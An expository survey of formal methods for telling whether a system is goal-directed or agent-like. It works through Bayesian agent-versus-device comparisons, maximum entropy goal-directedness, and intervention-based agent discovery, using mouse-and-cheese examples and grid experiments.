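The intentional stance can also succeed trivially. Dennett imagines treating the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew it would, and Dennett chose its "beliefs" to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

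Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They begin with examples from Dennett's later chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain it. A thermostat is a borderline case because its reactive rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

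The third example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It contains a neural network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a mechanism would require listing a huge number of seemingly arbitrary weights, but describing it as an agent that wants to win takes only a few words. So a system can be entirely reactive inside and still be easier to describe as an agent.

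### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer in "Agents and Devices" sees a sequence of inputs to a system, *x*, and the system's outputs, *y*. The calculation has four steps.

1. List the possible devices. Each device *d* is an input-output rule that gives some probability to the observed outputs. Give each rule a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average: M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x).
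2. List the possible goals, each in the form of a utility function *u*. For each goal, work out which actions would be best in the system's environment. Assume that an agent with that goal takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so that agents can make mistakes. This gives a probability π_u for the observed outputs, and the weighted average over goals is M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).
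3. Before looking at the behaviour, give "device" and "agent" a probability of ½ each.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability. The halves cancel, leaving P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averages, or "mixtures", keep the comparison fair. For any behaviour, a long enough list of rules will include one that fits it perfectly, so the best-fitting rule would nearly always win. In a mixture, that rule has only a small weight, and the rules that predicted something else lower the average.

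As a small worked example, suppose the mouse faces ten trials, with the cheese on the left in five and on the right in five. The observer considers only one goal, getting the cheese, and doesn't know ε, so they give equal weight to all values from 0 to 1. Each device has one fixed probability of going left when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right, and the observer again gives equal weight to all values.

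If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, the device mixture gives its first move on each side a probability of ½, its second ⅔, its third ¾, and so on. The probabilities for five moves on one side multiply to 1/6, and those for both sides multiply to 1/36. The agent mixture follows the same series, but it estimates only how often the mouse takes the best move, so it counts the moves from both sides together. The probabilities for all ten moves then multiply to 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 77%.

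| The mouse's ten moves | Probability under devices | Probability under agents | Posterior for "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the cheese every time | 1/36 | 1/11 | 77% |
| Away from the cheese every time | 1/36 | 1/11 | 77% |
| Left every time | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 1% |
| To the cheese three times out of five on one side and twice out of five on the other | 1/3,600 | 1/2,772 | 56% |

The static mouse in the third row clearly comes out as a device. The second row is less satisfactory. A mouse that always avoids the cheese looks like an agent that wants the cheese but always gets it wrong, because ε can be anything up to 1. Limiting ε to values below ½ would rule out such agents, but the observer can't infer that assumption about agents' rationality from the mouse's behaviour.

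In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point. They split an agent into a goal and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and contains all the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. They also argue that if a reasonable goal and planner explain someone's behaviour, then the opposite goal with a reversed planner explains it equally well and is about as simple.

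### Results in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on the object in a grid with walls and four balloons, each a different colour. At each step the object moves up, down, left or right. A device can respond only to its last move and to the cell in front of it, which may be empty or contain a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations, and about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each situation. As with the mouse, the mixture also includes rules that are partly random. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon.

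The probability of any exact path is tiny, so the results are given as negative log likelihoods, −ln P, which one can think of as the length of a particular description of the path. A lower value means a better prediction. The values for each step are added together, and a blind guess among four moves adds ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Behaviour of the object | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
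| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

An observer can calculate the odds that an object is an agent by raising *e* to the difference between two negative log probabilities, one from the device mixture and one from the agent mixture. For the object that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture gave the path a probability of about 1 in 82,000 (a negative log of 11.31), and the device mixture gave it about 1 in 77 million (18.16). The difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 944, so the odds are about 944 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of about 99.9%.

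The wall-following object might seem to want to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once one knows the rule, which is to turn when there is a wall in front. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the cost of 45.55 shows only that the object was not heading for a balloon. Adding the goal would probably not help much, because it is so vague. In the middle of an open floor, every move avoids the walls equally well, so the goal predicts almost nothing, while the rule predicts that the object will go straight on. Similarly, the goal of reaching the ground doesn't imply that the stone will follow a parabola.

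The object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon still counts as an agent, by odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The method therefore doesn't require an agent to be efficient. According to Orseau and colleagues, the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

Describing the object that seems to change goals as an agent requires an extra assumption. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.14 and the device description 64.49, where lower is better, because much of the path leads away from any one balloon. Orseau and colleagues therefore let agents switch goals with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so that switching becomes rarer over time. This lowers the agent description's score to 30.30. Allowing for switches that never happen raises the score by at most ln(*t* + 1), which is only about 4.6 after 100 steps. But the same path goes from strong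 evidence for a device to strong evidence for an agent just because the observer has changed the definition of an agent.

### Random moves and the missing third class

For the object that moved at random, the scores differ by 2.47, which gives a probability of 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent. The object's moves didn't depend on what was in front of it, despite the high probability for a device. The method assumes that every path comes from a device or an agent, so the two probabilities have to add up to 1. The 0.92 therefore means only that a device explained the path less badly than an agent did. Orseau and colleagues note that random behaviour is hard to explain either way.

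Whether noise is classified as an agent or a mechanism can depend on details. In the mouse example, the last row of the table looks like coin-flipping, and the calculation slightly favors "agent" for that row.

A simple remedy is to add a third hypothesis, pure chance, under which each of the four moves always has a probability of ¼. The negative log-probability of a path of 100 moves is then 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than both 141.64 and 144.11. If all three hypotheses start with a probability of ⅓, chance ends up with about 95%, devices with about 5% and agents with less than 1%. (The published breakdown of the random path counts only 99 moves, which would lower the figure for chance to 137.2 and strengthen the result.) For the mouse in the last row, the probability under pure chance is 1/1,024, which is also higher than under either of the other hypotheses.

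The chance hypothesis predicts the random path better than either mixture, even though both mixtures include something like it. One of the devices makes each move with equal probability in every situation, and an agent with a large ε behaves almost at random. The best-fitting ε for this path was about 0.6. But each mixture also gives weight to many other possibilities that predicted the path less well, while the chance hypothesis has no parameters to estimate.

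The chance hypothesis does less well if it allows a random strategy to favour some moves over others and the observer has to estimate those preferences from the path. The published counts then give it a score of about 141.2, barely better than the device mixture's 141.64 (lower is better). In that case, a hundred moves are too few to tell a random strategy from a reactive rule.

Adding pure chance as a third hypothesis doesn't change the result in the clear cases. Describing the 25 steps in circles as pure chance would take 34.7, almost twice as much as the device description. For the 66-step route to the blue balloon it would take 91.5, well above the agent description's 72.04. Static behaviour needs no separate class, because "always make the same move" is an input-output rule. However, an observer who wanted to tell static objects from reactive ones would have to compare the rules within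 the device mixture.

### How much depends on the list of goals?

Having only four balloons as possible goals makes the calculation easy, but it also strongly affects the result. If the observer had started with 4,000 equally likely goals, and none of the added goals predicted a path to the magenta balloon, the right goal would have a thousandth of its former weight. This would add ln 1,000, or about 6.91, to the negative log probability for an agent, raising it from 11.31 to 18.22. That is just above the device's 18.16, so the odds of 944 to 1 in favour of an agent would disappear.

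Adding finer versions of the original goals creates a different problem. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. A thousand such versions may all predict the same moves. If the observer splits the original goal's probability among them, the total probability for "agent" stays the same, but the observer can't tell from the mouse's path which version it has. The observer can therefore be much surer that the mouse has a goal than of what the goal is.

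If every conceivable goal is allowed, then any system has a goal, which brings back the problem of the stopped clock. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome a score of zero fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. The paper concludes that an observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to pick out the meaningful goals.

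McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a theorem along these lines. They consider pairs made up of a goal and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and ask which behaviours are the only best response to some such pair. The answer is all deterministic behaviours and no others. For any deterministic behaviour, one can invent an environment in which a single departure from it destroys all hope of success. A behaviour that is partly random can't be the only best response, because it is a blend of deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well. (This holds when memory is unlimited. A forgetful driver who can't tell one motorway exit from the next may do best by leaving at random.)

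McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge to the approach of "Agents and Devices". It rules out any test based only on whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something. Orseau and colleagues instead test whether goals predict the behaviour better than rules do, so the theorem doesn't rule out their method. But their method then relies entirely on the weights it gives to goals to exclude contrived ones. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't yet determine which goals and beliefs are better or more natural to attribute.

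### Rules and starting probabilities

The list of devices matters as much as the list of goals. The devices in the grid respond only to the last move and the cell in front, so none can have a rule such as "go left in the third row". A device with a map could have a separate instruction for every cell and follow the shortest path to a balloon. A mixture of such devices would have far more instructions to estimate, so a single walk would still favour the agent. But if the object made the same journey a thousand times, the penalty for learning those instructions would be spread over so many moves that it would hardly matter.

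Changing the starting point could separate the two descriptions again. The goal immediately predicts a new path to the same balloon, while a table of instructions predicts nothing for cells the object has never visited. The observer therefore learns much more from behaviour in new circumstances than from repetition.

The starting probabilities of ½ are also a choice. An observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would divide the odds of 944 to 1 by a thousand. The probability that the object heading for the magenta balloon was an agent would then be slightly under ½. More evidence can overcome this starting bias, as long as the two descriptions keep making different predictions.

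Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. Dennett held that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. Whether that is enough to make agency real is a separate dispute. Another objection to the calculation is that driftwood would look like an agent if a current happened to carry it along the best path to a balloon.

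### A universal prior

Orseau and colleagues also consider including every rule that a computer could follow, instead of choosing the rules by hand. This option is based on the work of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Each device is a computer program, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple rules count for more than complicated ones. If any computable rule describes the system, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as that rule.

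However, one of these programs is an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal as input, works out the best actions and outputs them. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, an observer who can describe something as an agent can also describe it as a device using at most *c* extra bits. So M_d is at least 2^(−c) · M_g, and the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2^c to 1.

If the interpreter were only ten bits long, the odds could never exceed 1,024 to 1. A real interpreter would be much longer, so the limit would be enormous, but longer observation would not raise it. In the grid, however, each new journey to a balloon can add to the agent's advantage, because no device there can plan.

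A similar limit applies in the other direction if the goals also include everything computable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a trivial goal that gives a score of 1 for doing whatever the rule prescribes and 0 for doing anything else. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will follow the rule exactly. The goal takes barely more bits to write down than the rule, so the agent description of a deterministic device can't be much longer than the device description. With universal priors on both sides, the comparison between agents and devices depends largely on the fixed number of bits needed to translate one description into the other, which varies with the programming language.

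To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest a "speed prior" for devices, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Planning usually takes a lot of computation, so a device that imitates an agent by planning is heavily penalised. The agent mixture isn't penalised for planning, because the observer calculates the best actions without counting the time this takes. If the goals can represent every device, everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). The adjustment may be reasonable, but the observer can't determine from the behaviour that the penalty should be doubled rather than, say, tripled.

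### Other ways to make the comparison

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposed a score in bits that does not define a separate class of devices. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) explains how it relates to "Agents and Devices". For each goal, an observer takes the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the observed system does, and subtracts the complexity of the goal. The score is the largest difference for any goal. AlphaGo's network should score high, provided that no short program plays Go as strongly, because the goal of winning is easy to state. A policy that is a long list of arbitrary moves scores close to zero because no simple goal requires it. The score is difficult to calculate because the observer would have to search through all possible goals.

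Xu and Rivera's own method replaces devices with policies drawn uniformly at random. They compare the probability that a policy arises from drawing a random goal and finding a policy that is best for it with the probability that it arises from filling in a table of actions at random. The ratio of these probabilities is the policy's goal-directedness. Computing it directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to predict which way a policy was made and use Bayes' rule to convert its output into the ratio. Once a random table is filled in, the resulting policy always takes the same action in the same situation. The method therefore compares goals with arbitrary reactive rules and, like "Agents and Devices", leaves out random behaviour.

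The first test used 10,000 small simulated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck by choosing an action that left it in the same state. Policies made from goals got stuck less often and tended to keep more options open. In less structured environments, where actions led to arbitrary states, the best policies for 10,000 random goals were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so little distinguished them from random tables. Whether an observer can recognise goals from behaviour therefore depends partly on the environment.

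The classifiers did poorly on a harder test. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers should have rated these damaged policies as less goal-directed, but gave them about the same scores as before.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo start with a model of a system's internal states and a decision problem in which part of the environment is hidden. They then check whether the internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden part, and whether the system's actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. This method doesn't compare predictions and needs no list of alternative devices or starting probabilities, but the observer has to know how the system works inside.

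None of these methods has become standard. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, "goal" and "belief" still need definitions precise enough for measuring an AI system. For now, researchers can measure how difficult a task can be before a system fails about half the time, but this shows the system's abilities rather than its goals.

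## How can a strategy's distance from chance be measured?

The Bayesian comparison of agents with devices depends on which devices the observer lists. MacDermott and colleagues need no such list, because they measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is zero for a system that chooses at random and rises as the goal predicts the system's behaviour better.

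Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. A choice between two options has the most entropy when both are equally likely, as in a fair coin flip, and none when it always goes the same way. The calculation has four steps.

1. Pick a goal, in the form of a utility function *U*.
2. For each average utility that some strategy could achieve, find the most random strategy that achieves it.
3. Among these strategies, find the one that best predicts what the system does. Its accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's actual choices.
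4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability.

In symbols, for a strategy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(D | h) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π* runs over the strategies from step 2, *D* is a choice, *h* is what the system observes before making it, *n* is the number of options, and the sum covers all choices. E_π is the average over the situations that come up when the system follows π.

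Step 2 allows for agents that pursue a goal badly. An observer who predicted only perfect behaviour would have to reject the goal after a single mistake. By taking the most random strategy at each level of success, the observer assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

### Scores for the mouse

Suppose the mouse's utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side. For each success rate *p*, the most random strategy is to go to the cheese with probability *p*, whichever side it is on. Now take a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. A prediction based on *p* scores

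0.8 · ln *p* + 0.2 · ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

This is 0 for *p* = 0.5, 0.17 for *p* = 0.7, 0.19 for *p* = 0.8 and 0.15 for *p* = 0.9. The best prediction uses the mouse's real success rate, 0.8, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, because the best prediction, *p* = 1, is never wrong. A mouse that chooses by coin flip scores 0.

These scores use natural logarithms, so dividing 0.19 by ln 2 converts it to 0.28 bits. This is also the mutual information between this mouse's move and the position of the cheese, but the score and the mutual information are equal here only because both sides are equally likely.

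One can also read the score as evidence. If the mouse reaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the scores add up to 1.93, and e^1.93 is about 6.9, so the moves are about seven times as probable under the goal as under coin-flipping. For ten successes out of ten, the ratio is 1,024. This comparison favors the goal, because the observer picks the best-fitting success rate after seeing the moves. A coin-flipping mouse that happened to reach the cheese six times out of ten would score 0.02 per trial instead of 0.

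The same method works for other goals, such as being on the left.

| Strategy | Score for getting the cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always go to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always go away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0.69 |

### Trivial goals

The last row of the table shows that a static strategy can count as perfectly goal-directed toward what it already does, which is a serious difficulty. The static strategy "always go left" does no better than chance at getting the cheese. But it is the only perfect strategy for a mouse that wants to be on the left, so it gets the highest possible score for that goal.

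This is a case of the general problem that any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. Suppose the class includes every utility function that depends on where the cheese is and where the mouse ends up. All the deterministic strategies in the table then score 0.69, because each is the single best strategy for some goal in the class, and only randomness lowers the score. The measure no longer separates a mouse that wants cheese from one that always goes left, as it does when the goal is fixed, and it measures little more than how predictable the mouse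 is.

MacDermott and colleagues accept that, given a wide enough class of goals, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would tell us little. They propose defining goals over variables other than the system's actions, such as the state of the world afterwards. This doesn't help with the mouse, because in such a small grid, going left and ending up on the left are the same thing. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions, but "be on the left" is no more complicated than "get the cheese".

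A bigger grid would help more. If it had walls, a mouse that always moved left would sometimes get stuck, while a mouse that wanted to be on the left would find a way around them. The static mouse would then no longer score perfectly for the goal of being on the left. It does so in the table partly because it has only one choice to make.

Static strategies can also score well for a nontrivial goal. If the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, the best prediction is that "always go left" will succeed 90% of the time. The strategy then scores 0.37 for getting the cheese, almost twice the score of the mouse that goes to the cheese on 80% of trials. The measure depends on which situations the observer averages over, and in most of these the static mouse looks like a cheese-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. Two almost identical policies can get very different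 scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places.

### Three proved properties

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. The older method that MacDermott and colleagues adapted lacks this property. When the cheese utility is used directly in that method, the average log probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese is −0.13. Doubling the utility changes this to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way. The new measure searches over all levels of success, which cancels the change of units.

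The score is never below zero, because the uniform guess is always one of the candidate predictions, and a strategy that chooses uniformly at random scores exactly zero. The maximum score is the sum of ln *n* over all the choices, and a strategy reaches it if it is the only best strategy for the goal. If a system has four options and two are tied for best, the most random of the best strategies splits its choices evenly between them. A system that always takes one of the two then scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69, instead of the maximum of 1.39. The maximum also grows with the number of choices (ten two-way choices allow a score of 6.93), so one can't directly compare scores from problems of different sizes.

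Finally, a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. If nothing the system does changes the average utility, all strategies are equally successful and the most random of them is the uniform guess, so the score is the uniform guess subtracted from itself.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. For example, a system that is goal-directed toward the state of the world next week must also be goal-directed toward its state tomorrow. An observer can therefore look for evidence of long-term goals before the later outcomes occur, but the score won't show whether tomorrow's state is a means or an end.

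### Two experiments near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff squares and −1 anywhere else. For each policy, they calculated one score for the goal set by these rewards and another for the best goal a small neural network could find.

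One experiment replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the official goal and 26.1 for the best goal found. With 50%, these fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were below 0.1. This is to be expected, since a policy that acts almost at random isn't directed at anything.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is odd, because the policy with 10% random moves was still mostly following the official goal. The likely reason is that the measure models imperfect agents as making minor mistakes more often than serious ones. Random moves are just as frequent at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else, so this policy makes serious mistakes that the official goal doesn't predict. Orseau and colleagues' model of an agent, which errs at a fixed rate however serious the mistake, would fit this policy better. What counts as goal-directed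 therefore depends on which mistakes the observer expects agents to make.

The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three or four, and scored the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the official goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

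The score for the official goal mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, though it rises slightly at the end. More policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at that goal. The score for the best goal found stays high. When four squares count as the goal, the best policy heads for the nearest ones, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicts its moves better. The measure can therefore give a higher score to a goal that is narrower than the one the policy was built for. In the top row, the best goal found scores lower than the official goal because the neural network's search can miss the best goal, so its results are only lower bounds.

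### Seeking and avoiding

The avoiding mouse gets the same score as the cheese-seeking one because multiplying a utility function by −1 turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese" without changing the score. In the calculation, the most random strategy with a success rate of 0% is to move away from the cheese every time, which predicts the avoiding mouse's behavior perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score reflects how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a goal is an accident. Missing the cheese every time is just as unlikely to be an accident as getting it every time. As an alternative, they offer adding a minus sign to the score whenever a system does worse than a random one would. The avoiding mouse then scores −0.69 for getting the cheese and +0.69 for avoiding it.

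The signed version seems better for a known goal, since few people would say that a mouse running away from cheese is pursuing it. The choice between versions doesn't matter when the observer searches for the best goal among utility functions that include both seeking and avoiding, because the search will find whichever has a positive sign.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure goes wrong in three odd cases. In the first, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. All strategies are equally good there, so walking at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. They conclude that, as it stands, the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. In the second, a stone that craves cheese takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its random behaviour again matches its best behaviour. In the third, a black hole replaces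 the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

The proof about goals that a system can't affect resolves most of this. In the grid without cheese, every strategy has the same average utility, so every strategy scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true, but they are equal because none of them is goal-directed toward it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the same proof covers the stone.

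They are less sure about the black hole, because the answer depends on what "affecting" the utility means. A modeller might draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate, even though its fate is always the same, and the proof formally requires that there be no such arrow. But the proof works by showing that all strategies have the same average utility, which is still true here, so the score is still 0. The score could rise above 0 only if the utility also depended on something the mouse can change, such as which side it falls in from.

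The grid without cheese raises the opposite problem from the one they describe. A hungry mouse might search every corner of an empty grid, and many people would say that it is looking for cheese. The measure counts only goals that the system's choices can affect in the observer's model, so it gives the mouse 0. An observer could get a better answer by modelling the mouse as believing there is some chance of cheese in each corner, but those beliefs are not part of the behaviour that the observer set out to score.

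Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure treats a system as a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to its reasoning. They imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other's best move depends on whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these and other difficulties that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of something inside it.

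### Counting goals instead of choosing one

Xu and Rivera also compare goals with chance, but their ratio covers random goals in general instead of the one goal that best predicts a strategy. In symbols, it is

G(π) = P(π | random goal) / P(π | random table).

A score of 1 means that knowing a strategy was best for some random goal makes it no more likely.

In the mouse example, a strategy's score depends heavily on the kind of goal. Suppose each combination of cheese position and move has its own random reward. Left is then the better move half the time, whichever side the cheese is on, so each of the four deterministic strategies is best for a quarter of the goals. A random table also produces each strategy a quarter of the time, so they all score 1. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, going to the cheese is best for half the goals and going away from it is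 best for the other half. Those two strategies score 2, while "always left" and "always right" score 0. If the reward depends only on which side the mouse ends up on, these scores are reversed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, since under both measures, whether the static mouse looks goal-directed depends on which variables the observer chooses.

Xu and Rivera suggest excluding contrived goals by using sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few states. Sparse goals are simpler to specify, and a system that pursues them should need to look further ahead. In another test with the simulated taxi, they altered trained policies. Wherever a policy kept the taxi in the same state, they replaced that action half the time with one that moved it. Their classifier unexpectedly rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It had apparently learned that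 goal-directed policies seldom keep the taxi in the same state, which is only a rough guide to whether a policy is pursuing a goal.

Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every word or word fragment of a set of maths solutions, and others on only one or ten fragments chosen at random from each solution. A classifier could identify which copies had received the sparser training from their internal activity, even when the copies had learned from a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves traces, but not that it makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that outside toy examples they have no agreed cases to check their classifiers against.

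### Allowing for ability

A system may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance.

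Suppose two mice each get the cheese 80% of the time. The first always smells correctly where the cheese is, so it could succeed every time, and its score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The second has a nose that is right only 80% of the time, but it always follows it. It does as well as it can, so it scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can also allow for an unreliable nose, but only if the observer knows what the mouse smells. An observer who records only where the cheese is would give both mice 0.19, while one who knows what the second mouse smells would give it 0.69.

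The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores −1 if its nose is always right, so this measure needs no added sign. The measure can also give a static strategy the highest score. If the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, a mouse whose nose is right 80% of the time does best by ignoring its nose and always going left.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models current in early 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. They tested how well the model could measure in a separate task that only involved estimating a block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the main task.

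Most models performed below their own abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. The method's weak point is its estimate of ability, because a model that is also careless in the separate task will seem less able, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is.

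### Distance from the best strategy

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure both how far a system is from the best strategy and how random it is. A system can be far from both the best strategy and chance, like a mouse that always avoids the cheese. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square through grids with walls. Its moves became less accurate and more random as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which doesn't change its difficulty, made no significant difference.

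Some grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Their shared direction suggests that something other than chance caused these moves, but a measure based only on the official goal would count them as noise.

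Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be reasonable on the model's map, and an observer who sees only behaviour can't distinguish such a move from a random one.

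Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a system's goals can be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that probes given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. They conclude that systems don't directly encode their goals. But different networks can do the same task with quite different weights, so this result doesn't rule out finding a goal in the activity of a single network, as Arghal and colleagues did. Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument with the example of a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A probe might find "yellow" in the mouse's brain, but an observer would still have to look at its surroundings to learn that it was searching for cheese.

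## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its strategy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify. The paper calls it "accidentally optimal". It stops the water as well as anything could, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size and the water would flow past it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

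Kenton and colleagues object that the method in "Agents and Devices" uses only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock for an agent. They also object that it works poorly when a system has very few options, because the description of a strategy such as "go right" is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. Their test requires an experimenter to change the world and see whether the strategy changes too.

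### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse can't see the cheese before it moves.

If it tries to go right, it can get the cheese in two ways: it reaches the right square and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there instead. The total probability is

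0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Trying to go left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. The experimenter can reverse the cheese odds, the ice, or both.

| Chance that the mouse goes where it intends | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
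| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

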